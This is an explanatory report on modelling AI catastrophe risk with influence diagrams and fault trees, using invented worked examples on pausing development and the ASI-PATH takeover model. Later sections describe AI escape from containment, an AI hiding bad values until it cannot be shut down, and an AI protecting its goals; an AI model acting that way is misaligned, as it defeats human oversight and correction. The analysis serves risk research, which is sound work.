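# Governance and research choices as decision nodes in influence diagrams of AI risk

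## Influence diagrams and how they are solved

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision under uncertainty. Its arrows connect the choices a decision-maker has, the uncertain events that affect the outcome, and the value they put on each outcome. Given the probabilities and values, a person or computer can work out which choice is best on average. Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute devised the method in the 1970s for intelligence work, and analysts in business, medicine and government have since adopted it.

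Some researchers now apply influence diagrams to the risk that artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Much of the debate about that risk is over what to do: whether to pause development of the most capable systems, whether to cap the computing power used to train them, and how much to spend on interpretability (the study of how trained models work internally). An influence diagram treats the pause or the research budget as a choice and gives a separate probability of disaster for each option, whereas a forecast gives only a probability of disaster. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a model of AI catastrophe partly from influence diagrams but did not assign probabilities.

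### Nodes, arrows and tables

*A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) sets out the standard conventions. A **chance node**, drawn as an oval, is an uncertain event or quantity. A **decision node**, drawn as a rectangle, is a variable whose value the decision-maker sets. A **utility node**, drawn as a diamond and often called a value node, is the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximize or minimize.

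An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities of that event depend on the node the arrow comes from. Reading the arrow as cause and effect requires a further assumption, which matters a lot when the diagram is used to choose a policy. An arrow into a utility node means that the value of the outcome depends on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node is an **information arrow**, which means that the decision-maker knows the state of the node the arrow comes from when choosing.

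Bielza and colleagues illustrate this with an old textbook case. An oil prospector must decide whether to drill at a site without knowing whether there is oil. The prospector may first pay for a seismic test, which reveals the structure of the ground, and the structure is related to the amount of oil. The diagram has two decision nodes (test, drill) and two chance nodes (oil, seismic structure). Arrows run from oil and from the test decision to the seismic node, because what the prospector sees depends on the oil and on whether the test was done. An information arrow runs from the seismic node to the drilling decision. No such arrow runs from oil to drilling, because the prospector can't observe the oil before deciding. One utility node covers the cost of the test and another the return from drilling, and the total utility is their sum.

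Each chance node has a **conditional probability table**, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A node without parents needs only a plain probability. These tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024. Modellers therefore have a strong practical reason to leave arrows out. But leaving out an arrow is also an assumption that two things have no direct bearing on each other, and it is easier to overlook than a number in a table.

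The arrows also may not form a loop, so no event can influence itself through its own consequences. If there are several decisions, they must come in a definite order, and at each one the decision-maker must remember everything they saw and did before. Analysts call this memory requirement the no-forgetting condition. This assumption is safe for one prospector over one season but less so for a succession of governments.

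An influence diagram without its decision and utility nodes is a **Bayesian network**, a graph of chance nodes with their probability tables. A Bayesian network can give the probability of a catastrophe, or revise it after an observation, but it contains no choices and so cannot rank them. When there is only one choice, made before anything else happens, an analyst can fix the decision node at one option, compute the probabilities as in any Bayesian network, and repeat this for each of the other options. The AI safety literature also uses "causal influence diagrams", in which the decision-maker is an AI agent and the question is what its training gives it an incentive to do. In the diagrams this report covers, people make the choices and AI is part of what they are uncertain about.

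### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams were first applied to political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, which the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute was modelling in 1973 for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency wanted to know whether to devote more intelligence resources to the region. Analysts usually approached such problems with a decision tree, which has a separate branch for every possible sequence of choices and events. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, there were too many scenarios for a conventional tree, and the analysts first conceived influence diagrams as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgements.

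Bielza and colleagues credit the graphical convention to Allen Miller and the name to Ronald Howard, and note that the project's first paper was classified. However, *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974), an unclassified progress report to the Pentagon's research agency, lists in its references an internal memorandum from October 1974 entitled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". Coalescence means merging the parts of a decision tree that repeat one another, and Miller called it the key to large problems that would otherwise need too many probabilities. The report also describes how models grow, in a way that modellers of AI risk would recognise. Analysts keep adding variables that might matter, then use rough calculations to discard most of them, repeating this several times before solving anything in detail.

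Most people treat a paper by Howard and his colleague James Matheson as the founding one. It circulated for years as a 1981 technical report. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, explained that it had not appeared in a journal until *Decision Analysis* printed it that year, and that readers had to hunt for copies before then. This may be why accounts of the diagrams' date differ. Horvitz dated their introduction to the late 1970s, while Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, dated their invention to the middle of the decade, which fits Miller's memorandum better.

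At first, analysts used the diagram only to lay out a problem, then converted it into a decision tree to solve it. Ross Shachter published the first algorithm for solving the diagram directly in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), building on earlier work by Scott Olmsted. By then, artificial intelligence researchers were developing Bayesian networks, which had a more exact theory of independence between variables. Judea Pearl, a leading figure in that work, argued in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) that the original influence diagrams had only a mild effect on automated reasoning research because they lacked this formal basis.

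### Average over events, then pick the best option

The solution rule for a single choice takes one line. For each option *d*, take every possible combination *x* of the chance nodes' states, multiply the value of the outcome by the probability of that combination under that option, and add up:

Expected value of *d* = Σₓ P(*x* | *d*) × U(*d*, *x*)

The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest total, or the lowest if the quantity is something bad. This rule optimizes over what they control and averages over everything else.

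When a diagram has information arrows, the best option may depend on what the decision-maker has seen. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) works through a medical example. A disease that 10% of patients have tends to cause a pathological state, which tends to cause a symptom. The physician sees only whether the patient has the symptom, and must decide whether to treat. The outcome's utility ranges from 0 to 10 and depends on the treatment, the disease and the pathological state. For example, treating a patient who has both conditions scores 10, and leaving the same patient untreated scores 0.

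The calculation first averages over the disease and the pathological state, which the physician cannot see. For a patient with the symptom, the expected utility is 5.76 with treatment and 5.60 without. For a patient without the symptom, it is 4.42 with treatment and 8.98 without. The physician takes the larger figure in each case, so the best strategy is to treat if and only if the symptom is present. The calculation then averages over the symptom, which 30.75% of patients show, to give the expected utility of the strategy: 0.3075 × 5.76 + 0.6925 × 8.98 ≈ 7.99. This order follows the information arrows, with unobserved events averaged out before the choice and observed events afterwards.

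The expected values of treating and not treating differ by 0.16 on a ten-point scale for patients with the symptom, compared with more than four points for the others. The solution rule gives only the recommended act and not the size of this difference, so it helps to look at the expected values too.

A decision tree gives the same answer as an influence diagram but takes more work. The difference is small in the medical case, where Shenoy counts 59 arithmetical operations for the tree and 49 for the diagram. But a tree with 50 yes-or-no variables has 2⁵⁰ paths, more than a thousand trillion, which is too many to draw or fill in. An influence diagram also accepts probabilities in the direction people find easiest to judge. A physician, for example, can say how often a disease produces a symptom. A tree whose branches follow the order in which facts come to light needs the reverse, the probability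 of the disease given the symptom, which someone has to compute beforehand.

Decision trees are better suited than influence diagrams to asymmetric problems, in which some events or options exist only on some paths. Bielza and colleagues describe an electricity company that may build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none, and may first pay to test the advanced design's components. Without the test there is no result, and if the result is bad the regulator will not license the advanced reactor. The decision tree for this problem has 21 scenarios. An ordinary influence diagram has 144, because the modeller has to add a dummy test result called "no result" and attach a very large penalty to the forbidden option. AI policy has many asymmetric problems (the terms of a treaty matter only if states sign one), so modellers in this field should expect to add some artificial outcomes and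 penalties of this kind.

### The pause example

A small model of an AI policy choice shows the whole procedure. **All its numbers are invented** to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

A decision-maker can let the development of the most capable AI systems continue, or pause it for a time. Two uncertain conditions matter. The first, *S*, is that safety research has produced methods to keep these systems under control by the time they become dangerous. The second, *L*, is that a careful developer leads the field at that time. A pause gives researchers more time, which raises the probability of *S* from 0.6 to 0.7. But the careful developer complies with the pause and some of its rivals may not, which lowers the probability of *L* from 0.8 to 0.7.

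The diagram therefore has one decision node, with arrows to *S* and *L*. Arrows run from *S* and *L* to a third chance node, catastrophe, and from catastrophe to a utility node. The goal is to minimize the probability of catastrophe. No information arrow enters the decision node, because the decision-maker must choose before learning how either condition turns out.

Two arrows are deliberately left out. No arrow joins *S* and *L*, so the two are independent once the decision is fixed, and their probabilities can be multiplied. This assumption is open to doubt, since a careful leader would presumably fund more safety research. No arrow runs directly from the decision to catastrophe, so a pause changes the risk only through research and leadership. With these omissions, the model needs eight probabilities (two for *S*, two for *L* and four for catastrophe) instead of fourteen.

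The probability of catastrophe is 0.02 if research is adequate and a careful developer leads, 0.10 if research is adequate but a careless developer leads, 0.20 if research is inadequate but a careful developer leads, and 0.40 if research is inadequate and a careless developer leads. The table multiplies each figure by the probability of the corresponding state.

| State | Probability of catastrophe | State's probability if continue | Product | State's probability if pause | Product |
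|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* and *L* | 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.0096 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.0098 |
| *S*, not *L* | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.0120 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.0210 |
| *L*, not *S* | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.0640 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.0420 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.0320 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.0360 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | **0.1176** | 1.00 | **0.1088** |

Continuing carries an 11.76% chance of catastrophe and pausing 10.88%, so the rule selects the pause by less than one percentage point. The margin is small because the pause helps research but also weakens the careful developer's position. If it helped research without affecting the lead, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 9.72%, but the damage to the careful developer's position cancels more than half of that reduction.

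A pause might help research and might hurt careful developers, as is clear without a diagram. The diagram is meant to show the eight numbers and few arrows that the recommendation rests on. A reader who thinks a pause would shrink the careful developer's lead much more can change the 0.7 and recalculate, and one who thinks the model omits a route to disaster can say which arrow is missing. Two people who disagreed about a pause may find that they agree about its effect on research and differ only over who would be ahead afterwards, which is a narrower question and perhaps one on which there is evidence.

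Practitioners have long valued this benefit more than the recommended act itself. Horvitz thought influence diagrams worked best as a way to communicate with people who are not experts in the method, and Barrett and Baum expected their AI model to be useful for communication even without probabilities. Most of this evidence is testimony from people who build such models. Bielza and colleagues report that influence diagrams spread slowly in medicine and decision trees remained dominant, although analysts could choose freely between them. Still, a critic of the pause example can point to the number that seems wrong, replace it, and see what changes.

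## Choosing a policy versus observing one, and who does the choosing

A critic who doubts a number in the pause example needs a replacement. The obvious sources are the outcomes of earlier pauses and forecasts of what will happen if a pause occurs. Both can mislead, because people who pause development have often seen signs of danger first. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI committed to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. If such a company pauses, outsiders therefore have some reason to think the danger is greater than it seemed.

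### The same pause, observed and chosen

Suppose that alignment (getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend) is either hard or easy, with probability 0.5 each. Governments see some of the warning signs, so they are more likely to enact a pause if alignment is hard (probability 0.6) than if it is easy (0.1). A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 0.30 to 0.20 if alignment is hard and from 0.05 to 0.04 if it is easy. These numbers are invented, like those in the pause example.

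Suppose an observer knows these numbers but not whether alignment is hard, and learns that governments have paused. The overall probability of a pause is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the hard case accounts for 0.30 of that. So, for the observer, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 86%, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.857 × 0.20 + 0.143 × 0.04 = 17.7%. If the observer learns instead that governments have not paused, the probability that alignment is hard falls to 31%, and the risk is 12.7%.

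For a decision-maker, by contrast, the probability that alignment is hard is 50% under either option, because choosing a pause does not make alignment hard. The risk is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12.0% with a pause and 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5% without one.

| | Pause | No pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that alignment is hard, if observed | 86% | 31% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, if observed | 17.7% | 12.7% | +5.0 points |
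| Probability that alignment is hard, if chosen | 50% | 50% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, if chosen | 12.0% | 17.5% | −5.5 points |

In the same world, a pause looks harmful to an observer even though choosing one would reduce the risk. The size of this discrepancy depends on how strongly governments react to the warning signs. If they paused with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the hard case, the observed risk would be 16.0% with a pause and 15.9% without, so a pause would seem to make almost no difference. If they paused equally often in both cases, the observed risks would match the risks that result from choosing each policy.

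Pearl gave the two calculations different notation. P(catastrophe | pause) is the probability after observing a pause, which statisticians call conditioning. P(catastrophe | do(pause)) is the probability after someone intervenes to cause a pause. To compute the second, a modeller deletes every arrow into the pause node, sets the node to "pause" and calculates the probability as usual. *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2020) sets out this procedure. In the alignment example, the modeller deletes the arrow from hard alignment to the pause.

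*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains an extreme case, in which a common cause fixes the values of both *X* and *Y*, and *X* has no effect on *Y*. Observing that *X* is 1 makes it certain that *Y* is 1, but setting *X* to 1 does not change the probability of *Y*.

### What the arrows around a decision have to mean

A decision node in an influence diagram has, in effect, already had this surgery. Information arrows may enter it, but it has no probability table. The statistician Philip Dawid bases his account of causation on this feature. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) gives the example of a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. The person sets that variable themselves, so it has no probability distribution. They need one distribution for the outcome if they take the aspirin and another if they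 don't.

Those two distributions are difficult to obtain. Dawid distinguishes three regimes, in which someone imposes the treatment, someone withholds it, or an outside source the analyst doesn't control makes the choice. Data often come only from the third regime. To use them for a decision, the analyst must assume that the outcome depends on the treatment and not on how the treatment came about, and Dawid warns that this assumption will often be hard to justify.

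In the alignment example, the assumption fails overall but holds once we know whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, a pause carries a 20% risk however the pause came about. An analyst who could tell which past cases were hard could therefore still use the record, by estimating the risk separately for the hard cases and the others and weighting the two estimates 50:50. For AI, there is no agreed way to tell which cases are hard, and there is hardly any record.

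If the decision-maker has already seen warning signs, as is often the case, the diagram needs an information arrow from the signs to the decision. The signs are a good reason to raise the probability that alignment is hard, but the decision-maker's own choice to pause is not a further reason to raise it.

Not every arrow in the diagram has to be causal. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter define cause in terms of decisions. A choice is a cause of an event if the event could turn out differently under different choices. They then show that an ordinary influence diagram can include arrows that aren't causal, and lack arrows where there is a cause, and still be adequate for choosing, as long as it has the right probabilities for each option. A strictly causal form is needed to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether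 an earlier pause would have prevented a catastrophe that did occur.

Adding a decision to a network built for forecasting can give misleading results, because some of the arrows may not be causal. For example, a forecaster might draw an arrow from "serious incidents reported" to "alignment is hard" because incidents are evidence of difficulty. This works for forecasting, but if someone adds a decision to keep incidents secret, the model will compute that secrecy makes alignment easier and catastrophe less likely. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which mapped the main arguments about AI risk, also used some non-causal arrows, so anyone who adds a policy decision to such a model has to check that the arrows downstream of it are causal.

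### Conditional forecasts and prediction markets

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Prediction markets can produce one by cancelling all bets if the condition fails. Suppose a government in the alignment example asks for the risk of catastrophe with and without a pause. Perfect forecasters would answer 17.7% with a pause and 12.7% without one. If the government then chose the option with the lower figure, it would not pause, and the risk would be 17.5%, whereas pausing would have made it 12.0%.

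The forecasts are already correct, so more skilled forecasters or a larger market wouldn't help. The government needed to ask about the effect of causing a pause, but instead asked about worlds in which one happens.

The government could ask for separate forecasts for the hard and easy cases, which would give 20% against 30% and 4% against 5%, although someone would have to define "hard" well enough to settle the bets. It could also ask about a pause that happens for reasons unrelated to danger. If a coin toss decided whether to pause, the observed figures would be the ones the government needs, 12.0% and 17.5%. Or it could share everything it knows with the forecasters just before it decides, so that they learn nothing more from its decision about how hard alignment is.

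Someone who reads that catastrophe is more likely "given a pause" should find out how the forecasters imagined the pause coming about. Without that, the gap between the conditional forecasts with and without a pause doesn't show whether pausing would raise or lower the risk.

### Whose choice the node represents

A decision node also has to belong to someone. "Pause" could be a choice by one company, one state or the parties to a treaty, and each of these actors has its own diagram. A law that imposes a pause is a chance node in a company's diagram but a decision node in a legislature's, where companies' compliance is a chance node.

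A medical example from Heckerman and Shachter fits the legislature's position. A physician recommends a treatment, and the patient may follow the advice, do the opposite, or take or refuse the treatment regardless of the advice. The physician decides what to recommend, but whether the patient takes the treatment is uncertain. Similarly, a legislature can order a pause but can't directly decide whether development stops.

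The way a decision-maker brings about a result can also have effects of its own. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a physician paying a patient to take a treatment. A small payment affects only whether the patient takes the treatment, but a large one might also let the patient buy better health care, and so affect the patient's health by a second route. Similarly, a government that seized data centres to enforce a pause would also change who leads the field, and the diagram would need an arrow for that effect.

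The size of an effect can depend heavily on who the decision-maker is. In the alignment example, a government that can impose a pause lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points by doing so. For a campaign group, the pause is a chance node. If its campaign raises the probability of a pause by two percentage points whether alignment is hard or easy, it lowers the risk by 0.02 × 5.5, or about 0.11 percentage points. The group might still think this worth its budget, but it would be wrong to credit itself with the full 5.5-point reduction.

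So far the other parties have been chance nodes. If their choices depend on what they want and on what they expect others to do, a modeller can represent them as decision-makers too, in a **multi-agent influence diagram**. Koller and Milch introduced these diagrams in 2001. Each agent has its own decision and utility nodes, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains, and all agents share the chance nodes. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

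Suppose two rival companies each decide whether to pause. The risk of catastrophe is 18% if neither pauses, 14% if one does and 10% if both do. Each company counts a percentage point of risk as a loss of one unit, and a company that continues while the other pauses takes six units of business from its rival. The table gives one company's total payoff, again with invented numbers.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
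|---|---|---|
| Company continues | −18 | −8 |
| Company pauses | −20 | −10 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue, and the risk is 18%, although both would prefer that both pause. A treaty body able to bind them would have a single decision with two options, and would choose the pause, with a risk of 10%. A company that cared only about the risk of catastrophe would pause even if its rival continued, since that would lower the risk from 18% to 14%. Anyone who recommends a pause based on such a model needs to specify who would pause and what their goal is.

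People in the field know this incentive. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said in August 2026 that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, note that these diagrams are often more compact than game trees, and that a modeller can often split a large one into smaller games that are much faster to solve. But when they wrote, they knew of no software for reasoning about games in this form. The modeller also has to supply every rival's values, which outsiders can only guess at, and assume that rivals pursue them consistently. Modelling a rival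 as a chance node requires only probabilities, one set for each option the decision-maker has. This is often the better choice, provided the modeller remembers that rivals may respond to the decision, perhaps even by speeding up.

### What "pause" has to specify

Even with one decision-maker, "pause" is too vague an option to evaluate in an influence diagram. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, but the pauses involved different stages of training. Most affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. One affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

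| Pause | What stopped | Length | What ended it, or was to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | RL training on the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Stronger safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
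| Anthropic, reported in August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, but longer for some environments | New automated monitoring, and manual review of some environments |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sufficient progress on security |

The pauses were all narrow in scope. eWeek reported that product work and most research continued during OpenAI's first pause. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that Anthropic's smaller-scale research went on during the November delay and would make up some of the lost time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September, observed that the campaign group PauseAI uses "pause" to mean something much broader and longer than what either company did. If a modeller credits a pause with extra safety research, as the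 pause example does, it matters a great deal which of these pauses they mean.

A single yes-or-no node for "pause" can't represent how long a pause lasts or which training runs it covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in RL training, but the largest run was still on hold when the company published it on 18 August. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that most of the company's RL had resumed by the end of August after a summer pause, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review.

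The September pause, which covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's top models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026), had no stated length when it began. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued for this kind of pacing in August, saying the point is to allow enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than to fix a delay in advance (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

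This may be sound policy, but it makes the length of a pause a chance node. The harder alignment is, the longer a company will need to meet its standard. Long pauses would then correlate with high risk even if every extra week reduced that risk, which is the same problem as in the alignment example.

An outsider could reasonably take the November delay as news about the state of Anthropic's safeguards, though probably weaker news than a pause that follows an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay, but that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

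All four pauses bound only the company that announced them. Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it said would need coordination between government and industry. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the pause example, the pause weakens the careful developer's position only because some rivals ignore it, and that loss cancels more than half of the benefit. A pause that bound every developer would avoid the loss.

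An option specific enough to model might require all developers in the states that sign a treaty to stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power for twelve months, or until an outside inspector certifies that their safeguards meet a published standard. This still doesn't specify whether developers may continue smaller experiments during the pause, which could heavily affect the research gain in the model.

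## Interventions attached to failure events: the ASI-PATH model

The pause example has one decision and two broad conditions (adequate research and a careful leader). Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model, published in 2016, splits the route to catastrophe into much smaller events and attaches five interventions to them.

The ASI-PATH model covers one scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. In a process called takeoff, each version builds a better one until the result is a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of a lead to dominate the world completely, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

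The main part of the model is a **fault tree**, which works down from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Logic gates join the events. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it do, while an OR gate requires only one of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reactor safety study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

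### Six conditions and five interventions

Catastrophe requires all six conditions at the top of the tree. The AI gains control if a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, someone builds a seed AI, and containment fails. It then causes a catastrophe if humans fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

Because this level has only AND gates, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. An intervention that halves any one of them halves the probability of catastrophe.

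Halving the probability of the ASI-PATH route halves the total risk only if there is no other route to catastrophe. Sotala (2018) argued in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that concentrating on one scenario makes people miss the alternatives. An AI might need to excel only at biological or cyber warfare. A company might voluntarily hand an AI control because it is profitable. Several weak AIs might each attack early, for fear that another will act first. Adding such routes puts an OR gate above ASI-PATH. Suppose the ASI-PATH route has a 10% chance and the other routes together have an independent 10% chance. The total is 19%, and halving the probability of the ASI-PATH route lowers it to 14.5%, a cut of about a quarter. Barrett and Baum acknowledged that other AI scenarios could do great harm, and said they chose this one because it had received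 so much attention.

The interventions enter lower in the tree, as decision nodes with arrows to particular failures.

| Intervention | What it involves | Failures it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Panels that assess research projects and steer or stop the risky ones | Creation of each type of seed AI; creation of a superintelligence without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Funding, open platforms and norms of responsibility | Failure of human attempts to give the AI safe goals |
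| Enhancing humans | Technology, such as brain–computer interfaces, that helps people keep up with AI | Failure to limit a slow takeoff |
| Confinement | Restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software | Escape from containment |
| Enforcement by other AIs | AIs that prevent other AIs from gaining control | Escape from containment |

Different actors control these interventions. A government or a funder could set up a review board, but the developer has to build confinement into the system, and enforcement works only if someone has designed earlier AIs to do it. Barrett and Baum listed governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and researchers as possible actors, but did not assign decision nodes to them. They also described no utility node. The implied goal is to make the top event less likely, and the model does not include the cost of each intervention.

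### Thirty arrows for one intervention

Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from review boards to every bottom event in the part of the tree under "seed AI is created", rather than one arrow to that event, because a review board may affect some projects much more than others. It might work well on an AI modelled partly on the human brain, which could take a large dedicated project, but poorly on an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet. Similarly, enhanced humans might be better at controlling an AI's access to the equipment for making faster hardware than at limiting improvements to its software.

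The number of arrows grows quickly. To model efforts to encourage safety research, Barrett and Baum distinguished three kinds of attempt to give an AI safe goals: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and anything else. Each kind can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom events, and so 30 effect sizes for a single intervention. A yes-or-no choice about funding safety research would need 60 probabilities, two for each event, one with the funding and one without.

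Barrett and Baum gave two examples of how these effects might differ. Encouragement might easily persuade developers to attempt a proof before launch, but it might do little about a mistaken theory discovered during takeoff, when there may be no time to develop a better one.

The differences matter because OR gates join the ten bottom events for each kind of attempt, so any one of them is enough to defeat it. If each event independently has a 5% chance of happening, the attempt fails 40% of the time. Eliminating one event would reduce this only to 37%, whereas lowering all ten from 5% to 4% would reduce it to 34%. A funder therefore can't tell whether a programme is worth the money just from knowing that it is very good at preventing coding errors.

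Barrett and Baum quantified none of these effects. They thought many of the model's parameters were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, so each event in the published model either happens or doesn't. A companion chapter, Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, proposed asking AI specialists which steps the model should contain and technology forecasters how long such steps usually take.

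The chapter also compared two policies by the cost of reducing risk. Giving up the development of superintelligence might reduce the risk greatly, but it would be expensive to enforce and would forgo the technology's benefits. Safety research might also reduce the risk, and would cost much less. Barrett and Baum concluded that research could be the better value "depending on the details". It is hard to conclude much more without estimates of how much each policy would reduce the risk. Ten years after ASI-PATH, Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk was qualitative, and therefore difficult to use for choosing between policies.

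### Gates marked "AND/OR?"

The tree is missing numbers, and Barrett and Baum also didn't know which logic gates to use in one part of it, where they labelled two gates "AND/OR?".

The lower of these gates joins four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI before launch: goals that will be safe once the AI is superintelligent, goals that stay the same as it improves itself, openness to further training during takeoff, and a catch-all for anything else. Because the events in a fault tree are failures, an AND gate means that safety is lost only if all four measures fail, so one working measure is enough. With an OR gate, all four have to work, because any single failure is enough to lose safety.

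If an AI stays open to training, people can correct its goals during takeoff, so it may not matter that those goals were unsafe or unstable at launch. This favours an AND gate. But safe goals may be useless if they change as the AI improves itself, which favours an OR gate.

An intervention's value depends heavily on the choice of gate. Suppose each measure fails independently with probability 0.2, and a research programme lowers that probability to 0.1 for one of them.

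- If all four must fail together, the overall failure probability starts at 0.2⁴ = 0.16% and falls to 0.08%, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points.
- If any one failure suffices, it starts at 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59.04% and falls to 53.92%, a reduction of 5.12 points.

In absolute terms, the same programme reduces risk 64 times as much under the OR gate as under the AND gate. Under the AND gate, improving one measure helps only when the other three have all failed, which happens 0.8% of the time, whereas under the OR gate it helps only when the other three have all worked, which happens 51.2% of the time. The proportional reduction is larger under the AND gate, where the programme halves an already very low risk, than under the OR gate, where it cuts the risk by about 9%.

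The gate also affects which measure to work on. Lowering one measure's failure probability by a given amount helps most with the most reliable measure if any one measure is enough, and with the least reliable if all four are needed.

The upper "AND/OR?" gate joins the measures taken before launch with those taken during takeoff. Barrett and Baum suggested calculating the result for every combination of gates, perhaps assigning each a probability. The table shows the result of each combination for the same research programme, also assuming that the measures taken during takeoff fail independently with probability 0.2.

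| Measures before launch | The two stages | Overall failure without the programme | Reduction from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either stage is enough | 0.03% | 0.02 points |
| All four are needed | Either stage is enough | 11.8% | 1.02 points |
| Any one is enough | Both stages are needed | 20.1% | 0.06 points |
| All four are needed | Both stages are needed | 67.2% | 4.10 points |

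If all four combinations are equally likely, the programme lowers the chance of failure by 1.3 percentage points on average. Almost four-fifths of this reduction comes from the case in which everything has to work. For anyone who gives that case a substantial probability, it accounts for most of the programme's value.

All these figures assume that the measures fail independently. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Suppose instead that all four measures fail in the same 20% of cases, those with the most capable AIs. The overall failure rate is then 20% under either gate. If the programme strengthens one measure so that it fails only in the 10% of cases with the most capable AIs, overall failure falls by 10 points under the AND gate, where any one measure is enough. It doesn't fall at all under the OR gate, where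 all four are needed, because the other three still fail in the same 20% of cases. The programme therefore reduces failure more under the AND gate, the reverse of the result with independent failures.

### Two experts in one model

In a follow-up, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) assigned numbers to the top of the ASI-PATH tree to represent a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticized Bostrom's arguments in print. They treated three of the six conditions as certain and matched each of the other three to a point of disagreement.

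On containment, Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough. Goertzel thought a half-developed AI would lie too poorly to hide bad values until people could no longer shut it down. Bostrom also thought it would be very difficult for people to give an AI safe goals, while Goertzel thought human values were only somewhat harder to learn than other complex concepts. Goertzel thought an AI might develop safe goals without human help, because superintelligent minds might converge on similar values. Bostrom argued that an AI would protect whatever goals it already had.

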